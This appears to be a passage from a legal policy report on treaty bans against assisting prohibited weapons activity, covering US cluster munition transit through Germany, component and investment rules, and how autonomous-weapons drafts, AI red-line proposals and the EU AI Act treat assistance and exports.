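German law addresses transit more clearly than the treaty does. Section 18a of the War Weapons Control Act forbids carrying cluster munitions through Germany, as well as importing or exporting them, and section 20a makes it punishable by prison to do so, induce it or promote it. The government told parliament in the Bundestag's *Umsetzung der Konvention gegen Streumunition* (2010) that section 18a implements Germany's duties under the convention in national law. That suggests German lawmakers thought the convention required a transit ban, though a country may legislate beyond what a treaty requires.

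According to The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, Germany's foreign ministry confirmed in 2012 that military orders barred German troops from transporting cluster munitions in their vehicles, and from ordering or assisting such transport.

In July 2023 the United States announced that it would send cluster munitions to Ukraine. Germany lies on an obvious route to Ukraine. Its foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said that Germany opposed sending the weapons. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier agreed but added that Germany could not block the United States in the present situation.

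That same month IALANA (2023), a lawyers' disarmament group, said that American transport aircraft needed German permission to cross the country and to land and take off at American bases there. It argued that the government could not grant this permission without violating the convention, and that officials who did should face trial. A letter posted by the website Themen der Zeit (2023), apparently addressed to prosecutors, added that the agreement on NATO forces obliges visiting troops to respect the host's law. The outcome of the letter is unknown. In August 2023 parliament's research service concluded that transit through Germany was banned, according to *US military stockpiles cluster munitions in Germany* (2024).

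On 25 July 2024 the German broadcaster ARD reported that 155mm cluster shells had been going from the US Army depot at Miesau through Germany and Poland to Ukraine. The US Army confirmed in writing that it stored two types there, the M864 and the M483A1. A Pentagon spokesman would not discuss routes, but Responsible Statecraft notes that he did not deny the deliveries. He said the American military moved munitions in line with its own international obligations. Neither the United States nor Poland is a member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so on this route only Germany had a duty under the treaty.

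At some point during the delivery, the United States handed the shells to Ukraine, which met the treaty's full definition of a transfer. The definition therefore does little to help Germany's case. Even if no transfer had taken place by the time the lorries reached the Polish border, Germany could still have been assisting the later transfer and Ukraine's use of the shells.

### What Germany did and what it did not prevent

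The German government gave figures on transport permits in two replies to parliament, the Bundestag's *Lieferung von Streumunition an die Ukraine und die Haltung der Bundesregierung* (2023) and *Die Haltung der Bundesregierung zu Streumunition* (2024). The figures cover all dangerous or notifiable military cargo, and nobody has published how many shipments contained cluster munitions.

| Activity | Public evidence | Germany's part |
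|---|---|---|
| Road transport | US forces applied to make 4,577 notifiable journeys in 2022, 4,053 in 2023 and 1,813 in 2024 up to 3 July | Handled the applications, without recording details of dangerous cargo |
| Coordination | The US Army says it coordinated all munitions movements with Germany's national movement control centre | Coordinated the journeys, if the US Army is right |
| Air transport | 436 permits in 2023, including 308 for cargo bound for Ukraine; 169 in 2024 up to 19 June, including 99 for Ukraine | Granted the permits |
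| Escorts and trains | Neither reply mentions them | Unknown |
| Storage and loading at Miesau | The US Army confirmed the storage | Did not prevent it |

Germany took active steps in handling applications, granting permits and coordinating journeys, but each step was routine. A clerk who clears thousands of convoys a year is in much the same position as a tanker driver who refuels whatever arrives, and few governments would call such work assistance unless someone in authority knew about the shells.

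The US Army and the German defence ministry disagree about what Germany knew. The US Army told ARD that the German control centre received precise documents on the contents of the loads. The ministry said it received only a rough classification that did not identify particular munitions, and the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said he knew nothing of the storage or the transport. Both accounts could be true if the documents named the shells but nobody on the German side read them closely, though the German state would then have had the information even if its minister did not.

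For flights, the government was uninformed because applicants for overflight did not have to give the exact type of munition. Its 2023 reply explained that the type makes no difference to the hazard assessment and that several types travel under one shipping name. That reasoning is adequate for a safety check, but it is a poor excuse for a state whose criminal law bans one of those types, since the state could add a question to the form. Under the broad definition of assistance that Human Rights Watch favours, leaving the question out could itself count as passive help.

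### The government's legal position

The government never argued in these replies that transit was lawful. When asked in 2023 whether the convention forbade helping anyone to transport cluster munitions, and whether sections 18a and 20a banned transit, it referred the questioners to the wording of the provisions. In July 2024, six days before the broadcast, it said that Germany fully observed its obligations and had no knowledge of its own about American stocks. It also said that the convention's bans applied only to members.

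That last point is true, but the assistance ban applies to Germany whether or not it binds the United States. Germany also can't easily appeal to Article 21, because it is one of the states that reject reading that article as an exception.

So the government's defence rests on what it knew. That defence is respectable for shipments before July 2024, if the ministry's account of the paperwork is right, but much weaker for any later ones. By then the US Army had confirmed the stocks in writing and ARD had reported where they were going, so if the government approved more munitions convoys from Miesau without asking about the cargo, it was choosing not to know. Deliveries to Ukraine continued after the spring. Human Rights Watch counted five American transfers up to April 2024, and Handicap International's *Major Findings Streubomben Monitor 2025* (2025) lists at least seven by October, some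 of them across Germany. It is not publicly known whether any crossed Germany after the ARD broadcast.

The German government was equally guarded about its duty to discourage the use of cluster munitions. When asked in 2023 what it had done to dissuade the United States, it said that it campaigned against the weapons worldwide and had no information that American forces had used them in Ukraine. But Ukraine, which is also outside the convention, had used them. When asked whether it was urging Ukraine not to fire cluster munitions from German-supplied weapons, the government declined to discuss confidential talks.

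It gave the same answer about a leaked cable from 2008. The questioners asked whether Germany had assured the United States that it could keep storing and transporting cluster munitions in Germany after the convention was signed. If it did, Germany had agreed to the shipments from Miesau in advance, and not knowing about a particular convoy would be a weak defence.

### What followed

Human Rights Watch called on Germany to have the stocks removed and to oppose any transit by land, air or water. In *Cluster Munitions* (2024), it said the shipments were a test of the assistance ban and also raised questions about compliance with national law. There is no public sign that Germany did what Human Rights Watch asked, that prosecutors brought charges or that another member asked Germany for a formal explanation under the convention.

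A prosecution would have faced serious obstacles. The United States has the first right to try its own soldiers for what they do on duty in Germany, so the likely defendants would have been German officials. Prosecutors would have had to show what those officials knew about particular shipments.

The opposition raised the issue again in August 2026, when Becker, Akbulut and colleagues (2026) put 26 questions to the government in *Produktion und Export von Landminen sowie Fragen im Zusammenhang mit Streumunition*. They asked what it had done since July 2024 to check the reports about the American depots, and what it had concluded. They also asked how it made sure that Germany did not become a hub for supplying cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines.

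### The American and Turkish plans of 2026

In August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress of a proposed delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine. This case may be easier to judge than the previous one because the plan is public. Handicap International reports that private companies from Türkiye, Bulgaria and the United States would handle the delivery. The separate American and Turkish plans that Human Rights Watch mentioned in September may well concern the same munitions, since American law generally requires other countries to get US consent before passing on weapons they got from the United States.

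Bulgaria is the only one of the three countries that belongs to the convention. The notice does not establish that the munitions would cross Bulgarian territory, and geography allows several routes:

- By land, a convoy from Türkiye would enter either Bulgaria or Greece. Greece is not a member, but its other neighbours, Albania, North Macedonia and Bulgaria, all are. Every practical land route therefore crosses at least one member.
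- By sea, a ship could cross the Black Sea to Romania or Ukraine, neither of which is a member, and avoid Bulgarian waters.
- By air, a plane could reach Romania over the Black Sea. If it went on to Poland without entering Ukrainian airspace, it would have to cross members such as Hungary and Slovakia.

The Bulgarian company's involvement is a problem on any of these routes, because the convention requires Bulgaria to prevent and punish prohibited activity by people under its jurisdiction. If the company bought the munitions and sold them on, it would be acquiring and transferring them, and the argument about transit would hardly matter. If it only arranged the shipping, it would be assisting a transfer between two states outside the convention. A Bulgarian export or brokering licence would then involve the government directly.

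Bulgaria also couldn't use Germany's defence, because the US Congress printed the notice in its official record and Bulgarian officials can find out about the shipment before it leaves. Bulgaria's government has said that the convention forbids hosting foreign stockpiles, and licensing the shipment would seem inconsistent with that position.

The Czech Republic, a member, may have faced a similar choice. Press reports described a plan by Greece, which is not a member, to send cluster munitions to Ukraine through Czech territory, but Handicap International says the campaign's researchers could not confirm that the delivery took place.

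### Different answers for mines and cluster munitions

In 2009, campaigners listed Britain, Portugal and Sweden among the states that considered the transit of landmines prohibited. All three now appear among the states that accept the transit of cluster munitions. The two treaties' wording is too similar to explain the change, and none of the three governments seems to have published an explanation.

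Britain's reason is easy to guess, since it relies on Article 21 and the landmine treaty has no such article.

Portugal and Sweden reject that reading, so Article 21 can't explain their position. They could point to the missing words "in any way", although it would be strange for a convoy's passage to depend on three words that most governments ignore. They may have given more weight to American convenience when the weapon was one the United States was more likely to use. Different officials may also have answered different questions several years apart, without either government noticing the inconsistency.

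The difference could also matter for the anti-personnel mines the United States promised Ukraine. Their route is not public, but a landmine treaty member that let them cross its territory could not cite Article 21.

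## Help with development and production: research, components and investment

Help with developing and producing weapons comes from engineers, suppliers and banks more often than from soldiers. The Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its members to develop or produce cluster munitions, so a member that helps anyone else do either is assisting a prohibited activity, even if nobody ever uses the weapons.

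The Cluster Munition Coalition reads "produce" broadly, to include loading, assembling and packaging submunitions for storage or combat, and modifying a weapon's original delivery configuration to improve its performance. On that reading, a company that packs bomblets into an ally's shells is itself producing cluster munitions, so there is no need to decide whether it is assisting. "Develop" is harder to define, because development begins with research that may not yet be aimed at any particular weapon.

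### Joint research and procurement

Allies often design and buy weapons together, and a government could call that "military cooperation" under Article 21(3). The paragraph lists cooperation separately from operations, so it presumably covers more than joint combat. It also applies to members' "nationals", which could include a civilian engineer on a joint programme. But it covers only cooperation with states, so a contract with a private arms company abroad would be hard to justify under it.

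Paragraph 4 leaves less room for help with development and production than for help with operations. It still forbids developing, producing and acquiring cluster munitions, and the drafters left the word "itself" out of these bans. A member that helps to run a joint design programme is developing the weapon, whoever builds it afterwards. A member that receives the weapon through a joint purchase has acquired it. The exception reading would permit, at most, help that stops short of joint development, such as lending the ally a firing range. Under the no-exception reading, even that is banned if the member knows what the ally is testing.

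Canada's law makes an exception for aiding and abetting during military cooperation that extends to developing and making cluster munitions. A Canadian government scientist could apparently help an American laboratory design a cluster shell without committing an offence. In December 2016 a Canadian senator introduced a bill to ban investment in producers of cluster munitions. According to *Worldwide investments in cluster munitions*, a survey by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the bill would have extended the same exception to people who helped others to invest. Canada still had no law against such investment in 2025.

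Researchers may not know at the start whether a design will be prohibited. The US Army plans to test by 2030 whether one of its guided rockets can dispense anti-armour submunitions. The resulting weapon may or may not qualify for the convention's exemption for weapons with a few heavy, target-seeking submunitions. A member state's laboratory that joined such a project to work on the sensor could reasonably make its participation conditional on the design staying within the exemption.

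### Parts with one use and parts with many

The Convention on Cluster Munitions doesn't mention components. A rocket motor for a cluster munition is not itself a cluster munition, so the ban on production may not cover the company that makes it. If it doesn't, the company would have to be covered by the ban on assistance.

The American company Orbital ATK made the solid rocket motor for the canisters inside the CBU-105, an air-dropped cluster bomb sold by Textron, also American. The Cluster Munition Coalition notes that the company made the motor only for that weapon. The United States has not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so this broke no treaty. Had the factory been in a member state, this would have been one of the clearest possible cases of assistance, because the company must have known that every motor it sold would go into a cluster bomb.

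Tungsten pellets are a much harder case, because a metalworks in a member state could be supplying them for a weapon the convention permits or for one it appears to ban. The US Army's new XM1208 artillery shell releases nine submunitions, each holding 1,200 pieces of tungsten, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026). Nine is below the convention's threshold of ten, but the exemption doesn't seem to apply because these submunitions burst in the air and spray fragments instead of each seeking out a single target. The convention does permit another American weapon, the alternative warhead for a guided rocket, which contains 160,000 tungsten fragments and no submunitions.

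How much the metalworks should have to find out depends on who places the order. If the shell's manufacturer sends the order with the shell's drawings attached, the metalworks knows what the pellets are for. If the order comes from a dealer who supplies much of the defence industry, nobody could expect the metalworks to trace every pellet. The harder case is a manufacturer that makes both weapons and doesn't say which one the pellets are for. Asking the manufacturer might settle the matter, and a supplier that avoids asking is behaving much as Germany did when it left the type of munition off its overflight forms.

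It seems fair to require a supplier to ask about end use when its customer is known to make cluster munitions, and to expect more care with a part made to that customer's specification than with a catalogue part. The government is better placed to check buyers further down the chain, because it can refuse an export licence until the final buyer has stated in writing what the parts are for.

Some investment laws use a simpler test. Ireland's law covers only components "specifically designed" for prohibited munitions, and the Dutch rules cover "essential parts" but exclude any part that also has other uses. Both would cover the rocket motor but not the pellets. That is reasonable for a bank, which never sees the company's orders, but it would be too lenient for a supplier that has the drawings.

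### Cluster munitions at a Paris arms fair

Producers also need buyers, and some look for them at arms fairs. At Eurosatory, held in Paris in June 2024, India's booth had promotional material for 155mm shells containing submunitions. South Korea's booth displayed submunitions, artillery shells and rocket warheads. The Cluster Munition Coalition reports that the organisers later removed the South Korean display. The Omega Research Foundation, which monitors the arms trade, posted at the time that the organisers had closed both stands after Amnesty International's French branch alerted them.

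India and South Korea are outside the convention, but France is a member. Its 2010 law bans selling and brokering cluster munitions, as well as assisting, encouraging or inducing prohibited activities, and punishes violations with up to ten years in prison. An organiser that rents out floor space for such a display is helping a producer find customers. The organiser here may not have known what the exhibitors would bring, and closing the stands was the right response. But organisers can ask exhibitors in advance, and a government that hosts a fair can require them to.

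A prosecutor might still struggle to show that the display encouraged anyone in particular, especially if encouragement has to have some effect. According to PAX, Spain's law prohibits advertising cluster munitions by any means, so a prosecutor there would not have to show that a visitor had placed an order.

### Whether investment is assistance

PAX regards financing a producer as a clear form of assisting production. The argument is strongest for loans and newly issued bonds, which give the company money directly. It is weaker for shares bought on a stock exchange, because the money goes to the previous shareholder. Demand for its shares makes it easier for the company to raise capital later, but this contribution is less direct, and pension savers whose funds track an index may not know they are making it.

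The Cluster Munition Coalition counts at least 38 members and signatories that have said the convention prohibits investment in the production of cluster munitions. Another 11 members have passed laws against such investment. Germany, Japan and Sweden have said that the convention doesn't prohibit it.

The statements behind the count of 38 vary widely. Ghana called investment a form of assistance that the convention bans. The Gambia said only that states "could do more" by stopping investment in producers, and Colombia referred to investment by governments. Denmark is on the list because of a guide to responsible investment.

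States divide differently on investment than on joint operations. Australia, Britain and Canada, which read Article 21 as an exception, say that the convention prohibits investment. Germany and Sweden reject that reading but consider investment lawful. Australia and Canada interpret the prohibition on investment narrowly, however. Australia's attorney-general said in 2010 that investing in a producer would be an offence only if the investor intended to assist the development or production of cluster munitions. Canada's government spoke of "knowingly and directly" investing in production. Someone who buys shares in a large arms company for the dividend would probably break neither rule.

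The members' joint documents don't settle whether the convention bans investment. Their 2015 action plan said that states "may wish to consider" laws against it, and the 2021 plan encouraged such laws. Neither plan said that the convention already banned investment, which suggests that the members hadn't agreed on this.

### National laws against financing producers

The Dutch law implementing the convention did not ban investment, which left the matter to investors until the Netherlands added a ban to its financial regulations in 2013. The table compares that ban with five other laws, using the texts that PAX collected.

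| Country and year | What the law bans | What the investor must know | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2007 | Financing a company that makes the weapons | Not stated | Index funds; the company's other projects, if it confirms their purpose in writing |
| Ireland, 2008 | Investing central government money in a producer | Fund investments require due diligence | Derivatives based on an index; companies that intend to stop production |
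| Luxembourg, 2009 | Financing cluster munitions | Must act "knowingly" | None stated |
| New Zealand, 2009 | Providing funds for development or production | Must intend or know that the funds will serve that purpose | None stated |
| Netherlands, 2013 | Direct investment in a producer by financial institutions | Not stated; institutions must take "adequate measures" | Indexes and outside funds in which producers make up under 5 per cent; the company's other projects |
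| Switzerland, 2013 | Financing development, manufacture or acquisition | Must act wilfully; accepting the possibility is not enough | Shares and bonds, unless they serve to get around the ban on direct financing |

The most important difference is whether a law bans financing the company that makes the weapon or only financing the weapon itself. PAX knows of no case in which a bank specifically financed a cluster munitions project. Arms companies take out general loans and decide how to spend them. The Swiss law may therefore prohibit a kind of financing that hardly ever happens, and so may New Zealand's if courts read it narrowly. In February 2016 one chamber of the Swiss parliament rejected a motion to extend the ban to all investment in producers.

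Belgium and the Netherlands ban financing for companies that produce cluster munitions, but allow it for those companies' other projects. A loan for a producer's civilian work frees the company's own money for the weapon. The exceptions for index funds are wider still. The Dutch ban covers an index fund only if producers make up at least 5 per cent of the index, which they rarely do, so it excludes very few funds.

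Knowledge tests cause fewer problems where somebody publishes a list of producers. Luxembourg added "knowingly" to its draft law after associations of bankers and fund managers objected that a bank could never be certain where its clients' money went. A list removes much of that uncertainty. Belgium's law required the government to publish one within about a year, but more than a decade later it still hadn't. The Dutch financial regulator draws up its list with the industry and can fine institutions up to €1 million.

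In 2011, Italy made financial assistance for developing or producing cluster munitions a crime punishable by three to twelve years in prison, but it didn't define financial assistance. Campaigners wanted a law that named the banned forms of finance and set up a list of companies. Parliament approved a bill in 2017, but the president sent it back because of its penalties. A separate investment law followed only in 2021.

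Financial institutions in Germany, Japan and Sweden have also taken steps against investing in producers, although their governments consider such investment lawful.

### Why companies stopped

The best evidence that investors can influence a producer comes from Singapore Technologies Engineering, the only cluster munitions manufacturer in Singapore, which never joined the convention. The company announced in November 2015 that it had stopped making them. Its president gave frequent questions from investors as part of the reason, in a letter to PAX quoted by The Monitor. The following month, Norway's Council on Ethics, which advises the country's sovereign wealth fund, recommended lifting the fund's exclusion of the company (*Recommendation 21 December 2015 to revoke the exclusion of Singapore Technologies Engineering*, 2018). The company had said in 2010 that it didn't make cluster munitions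 for export, so it may not have given up much business.

Textron, the last American manufacturer, is a weaker example. In August 2016 it told the US financial regulator that it would stop making the CBU-105 because orders had fallen. In the filing, quoted by Inside Defense, Textron explained that it had relied on foreign sales, which needed approval from the government and Congress, and that the political climate had made approval difficult to get. The facts support this explanation. Abramson and Jensen (2016), in *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*, report that the US government had suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia that spring after evidence of civilian casualties in Yemen. In June the House of Representatives came within 12 votes of strengthening the suspension. The American military had not budgeted for new cluster munitions since 2007.

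Investors may still have influenced Textron's decision. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* quotes a financial analyst who thought the weapon had kept many foreign funds from owning Textron shares, and that dropping it could open up most of Europe. But a benefit of the decision wasn't necessarily the reason for it. PAX (2016) also counted 49 institutions with nearly $12.5 billion invested in Textron between 2012 and 2016, so the company was not short of backers.

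The Cluster Munition Coalition also lists Orbital ATK among the companies that stopped partly because financial institutions asked questions. But Orbital ATK's motor had only one use, and the company had no buyer for it once Textron stopped purchasing.

### The contract with Tomer

The case of the Israeli company Elbit Systems shows the effect and limits of investor pressure. In 2018 Elbit took over the developer of a new cluster shell, the M999. The Intercept reports that it cancelled production after a backlash from investors in countries that had signed the convention. But Israel had set up a state-owned arms company, Tomer, with no restriction on making cluster munitions, and the US Army adopted the M999 under a new name, the XM1208. A 2024 Army document still listed Elbit as a production partner despite its pledge.

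In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a three-year contract worth at least $210 million to buy cluster munition shells from the Israeli company Tomer. The Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* gives the contract's ceiling as $829.1 million. A year later Mines Action Canada reported that Israel had resumed production under the contract. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so the deal itself does not break it. A member state could break the convention by supplying parts for the shells or testing them.

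Investors have far less influence over Tomer than they had over Elbit. Tomer is state-owned, so they have no shares to sell, and a bank's refusal to lend matters little when the customer is the Pentagon. Production may also have moved between companies in South Korea. Stop Explosive Investments' *Arms companies that have ceased the production of cluster munitions* reports that the large arms company Hanwha appears to have stopped making them, yet the country's defence ministry confirmed that a contractor made cluster munitions in 2024. Pressure on one company can move production elsewhere without ending it, though it may delay it.

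American companies could soon face this pressure again. In December 2025 the US Army began looking for domestic manufacturers able to make 30,000 XM1208 shells a year. If a publicly traded company takes the work, Dutch banks may have to sell its shares, and its suppliers in member states will need to know where their tungsten is going.

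## What AI rules and treaty proposals say about helping others cross a red line

Autonomous weapons are the only AI subject on which governments have spent years drafting something like a weapons treaty. They have worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty whose 128 members include the United States, Russia and China. It has five protocols on particular weapons, and members choose which ones to accept. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans using the weapon and transferring it to anyone, but doesn't ban assistance. Diplomats drafting under the convention therefore don't start from the wording "assist, encourage or induce", and so far they haven't adopted it.

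### The draft on autonomous weapons

A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 writing "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains no clause on assistance, joint operations or states outside the instrument. Under the closest provision, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" certain systems. As in the cluster munitions treaty, states could keep or transfer the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures.

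That paragraph would have barred a member from selling a finished weapon to an ally only if the weapon "cannot be used in compliance" with the laws of war. Few weapons would fail that test, since even a system that can't tell soldiers from civilians might be lawful against warships in mid-ocean, and a seller could always point to such a use. The paragraph also did not mention components, software, training or advice.

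The draft's lack of a ban on assistance matters less for use of the weapon than it did with cluster munitions, because the draft's prohibitions on use mostly restate laws of war that already bind every state. If an ally broke those laws, a state that knowingly helped could be responsible under Article 16, the general rule on assisting another state's wrongful acts. Article 16 would be much less useful against help with building the weapon, because building it may not break any rule that binds the ally.

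The gap appears when a text adds a rule that the ally hasn't accepted. The Red Cross (ICRC) proposed such a rule in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a ban on developing and using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, but the proposal leaves out that treaty's ban on assistance. If the officer's country accepted this rule and the ally did not, she could apparently help the ally use such a weapon against enemy soldiers, as long as the attack was otherwise lawful.

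The omission is a little surprising, because the ICRC warns in the same paper that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse these weapons. The ICRC did ask governments to keep all of the draft's existing prohibitions, including the one on transfers.

Campaigners did not press the point either. Bonnie Docherty's statement for Human Rights Watch on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. She wanted references to human rights law and a ban on systems that target people, but said both could wait for negotiations. She didn't mention assistance, although Human Rights Watch has argued for the broadest reading of the ban on assisting with cluster munitions. With four days left to save the text, she probably put other priorities first.

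### How the transfer clause disappeared

Later that week, on 3 September, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revision without the paragraph on manufacturing and transfers. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that replacing it with "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He left the subject for possible future negotiations.

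Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia did not mention the deleted paragraph but said it would have liked the text to cover transfers and the risk that weapons end up with someone else. Brazil had earlier taken one of the strictest positions on joint operations involving landmines, and Belgium is among the states that reject reading Article 21 as an exception.

Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan, the four states that hold the exception reading, all welcomed the revised draft that day. None of them asked for a clause protecting joint operations, but they did not need one because nothing in the draft would stop their forces from helping an ally. The chair had also asked everyone to be brief, so their silence is weak evidence of what they would accept in a treaty. If a later draft banned assistance, the same governments would very likely want a clause like Article 21.

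The United States came closest to raising the problem of allies with different obligations. Its delegate said that the states in the room belonged to different treaties and held different legal views, and asked for care in separating existing law from everything else. Türkiye went further the next day. According to a United Nations transcript, it understood the text to create no new obligations, and each "must" to bind a state only as far as that state's existing duties go. It added that nothing in the report affects legitimate research, development and industrial activity. On that view, a Turkish company could still write targeting software for an ally.

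### When a helper's sensor is part of the weapon

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Its definition covers any "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that dropping this requirement could extend the definition to much looser networks, in which one sensor finds a target, a separate program checks it and whichever weapon is available fires.

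In the coalition officer's case, her own country's drone found the enemy battery. If the ally's launcher were autonomous and took its data directly from the drone, the drone and launcher together might count as the weapon. Her country would then be supplying a working part of a weapon during an attack, and could find it hard to argue that it had only helped. A broad definition of the weapon can therefore cover some of the conduct that an assistance ban would prohibit.

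It would do that unreliably, though. The chair said the new wording means the same as the old. Under the old wording, Sari explains, a component counts as part of a weapon only if the weapon needs it to operate. A missile battery can fire without a weather report, so the weather station is not part of it. A launcher with its own sensors may not need the drone either. Even a broad definition only establishes what the weapon consists of, so someone would still have to decide whether the drone's owner had "used" the weapon.

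The chair also recorded an understanding that distinguishes a group of targets the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the machine chooses. Only a system that chooses within a class clearly meets the definition. So the strike may fall outside the rules on autonomous weapons if the officer sends the coordinates of one identified battery, but not if the officer tells the system to look for artillery. Under the cluster munitions treaty, by contrast, precise target data strengthens the case that the assistance is unlawful.

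### What the November conference decided

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November. Austria had said at the preparatory meeting that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and wanted states to decide for themselves how humans should control these weapons, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

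Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, and the proposal was weakened during Friday night. At about two in the morning, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, that phrase and the word "negotiate" had been removed.

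Only a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" remained, and it left the instrument's legal status open. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise describes a failure to agree on a mandate for a binding ban. Løvold mentions no discussion of assistance or allied operations, which is unsurprising given that governments could not agree on whether to negotiate.

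Løvold concludes that states serious about limiting these weapons will have to negotiate outside this convention. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties were negotiated that way, and the United States and Russia joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably bind many American allies but not the United States, so negotiators could no longer put off the question of assistance. A new protocol agreed in Geneva could have raised the same problem, because members of the convention can decline to join it.

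### Wider red lines and a draft agreement to halt

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, covers far more than weapons. It warns of engineered pandemics, large-scale manipulation and the loss of human control, and urges governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and its website later listed over 300, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, along with more than 90 organisations.

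The call is an appeal of a few paragraphs meant to gather signatures, so it understandably does not cover assistance, transfers or states that refuse to join. But some of the governments with the most advanced AI industries may stay out of the agreement it proposes. A member state could then obey every red line at home while its companies supplied the chips, data centres and engineers for a laboratory abroad that crossed them.

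With less than a month until the call's deadline, there is no sign of the agreement it sought. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states with companies, researchers and civil society. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, after the deadline.

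The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the race to build superhuman AI, published a full draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

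These controls would make much of what a weapons treaty calls assistance a violation in its own right. An engineer in a member state who works out a better training method for a foreign laboratory is doing the banned research herself, so nobody has to measure how closely her work contributed to the laboratory's model. Advanced AI also needs large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and tracking them would expose one of the most valuable kinds of help. A separate assistance clause would add most by covering help that is neither research nor training, such as a bank loan or a cheap supply of electricity.

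The draft is also much more aggressive toward outsiders than any of the disarmament treaties. Under Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty, members are to discourage non-members from using the weapon. The institute's draft would let members take protective action against dangerous development in a state that never joined, starting with measures such as sanctions and using force as a last resort. The draft is based on the view that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so a rule that only stops members from taking part would not be enough. A non-member government that doubted the danger would see this as a threat to attack it under rules it had never accepted.

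### Exporting what the EU bans at home

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and Article 5 lists the practices it prohibits. These include AI that manipulates people into significant harm, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. For most of these practices, the Act bans placing the system on the market, putting it into service and using it. It has no general ban on helping someone else do these things.

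The Act defines "placing on the market" as first making a system available on the Union market, and "putting into service" as supplying it for first use in the Union. It therefore seems to let a European firm export a system that is banned at home. For example, a French company that writes software to read factory workers' moods from their faces may not sell it to a factory in Lyon. But if the company sells only to a factory outside the EU, and nobody uses the results in Europe, it has neither placed the software on the market nor put it into service under these definitions.

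The drafting history supports that reading. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed extending the Act to providers who market Article 5 systems outside the Union, if the provider or distributor is located inside it. The final law left this out. EU courts would find it difficult to read into the Act a rule that the legislators considered and dropped.

A company that runs the software itself faces more legal risk. The Act covers "deployers", or professional users of a system, if they are established in the Union, and the ban on use has no wording on where the use must occur. A French manufacturer that monitored moods at its own plant abroad might therefore break a law that the French exporter could ignore. This is odd, because the exporter could spread the practice to hundreds of factories.

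Other EU law partly fills this gap. The 2021 regulation on dual-use exports can require a licence for technology designed for covert surveillance if it may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter who knows of such a purpose must tell the authorities. Governments argue about similar knowledge tests for weapons. Because the rule applies to covert surveillance, a camera that openly monitors workers' faces may need no licence.

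The Act also applies to providers and deployers in other countries when their system's output is used in the Union, so a European employer cannot have a foreign contractor do the banned analysis and send back the results. Unlike the weapons treaties, which protect potential victims anywhere, this rule protects people in Europe, and that difference largely explains why the Act does little to restrict exports.

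### Military and police cooperation under the Act

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the coalition officer would never have to consult it about an autonomous launcher. If a manufacturer sold the same recognition software to an army and a police force, the Act would cover the police version.

Article 2(4) of the EU AI Act is the closest thing in these texts to a clause on joint operations, though it concerns policing. It exempts foreign public authorities when they use AI in law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its members, provided that they offer adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Unlike Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty, which protects member states working with outsiders, the exemption covers the outside authority. A German police force working with an American agency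 is still a deployer with its own duties, and the Act has no rule on whether the force may ask the agency to run a search that would be illegal in Germany.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. A European laboratory could help design a social scoring system for a foreign government without the system ever reaching the Union market.

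### What the Council of Europe's convention adds

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe may join. Each party must assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban because they are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention has no list of banned systems, so parties can reach different answers.

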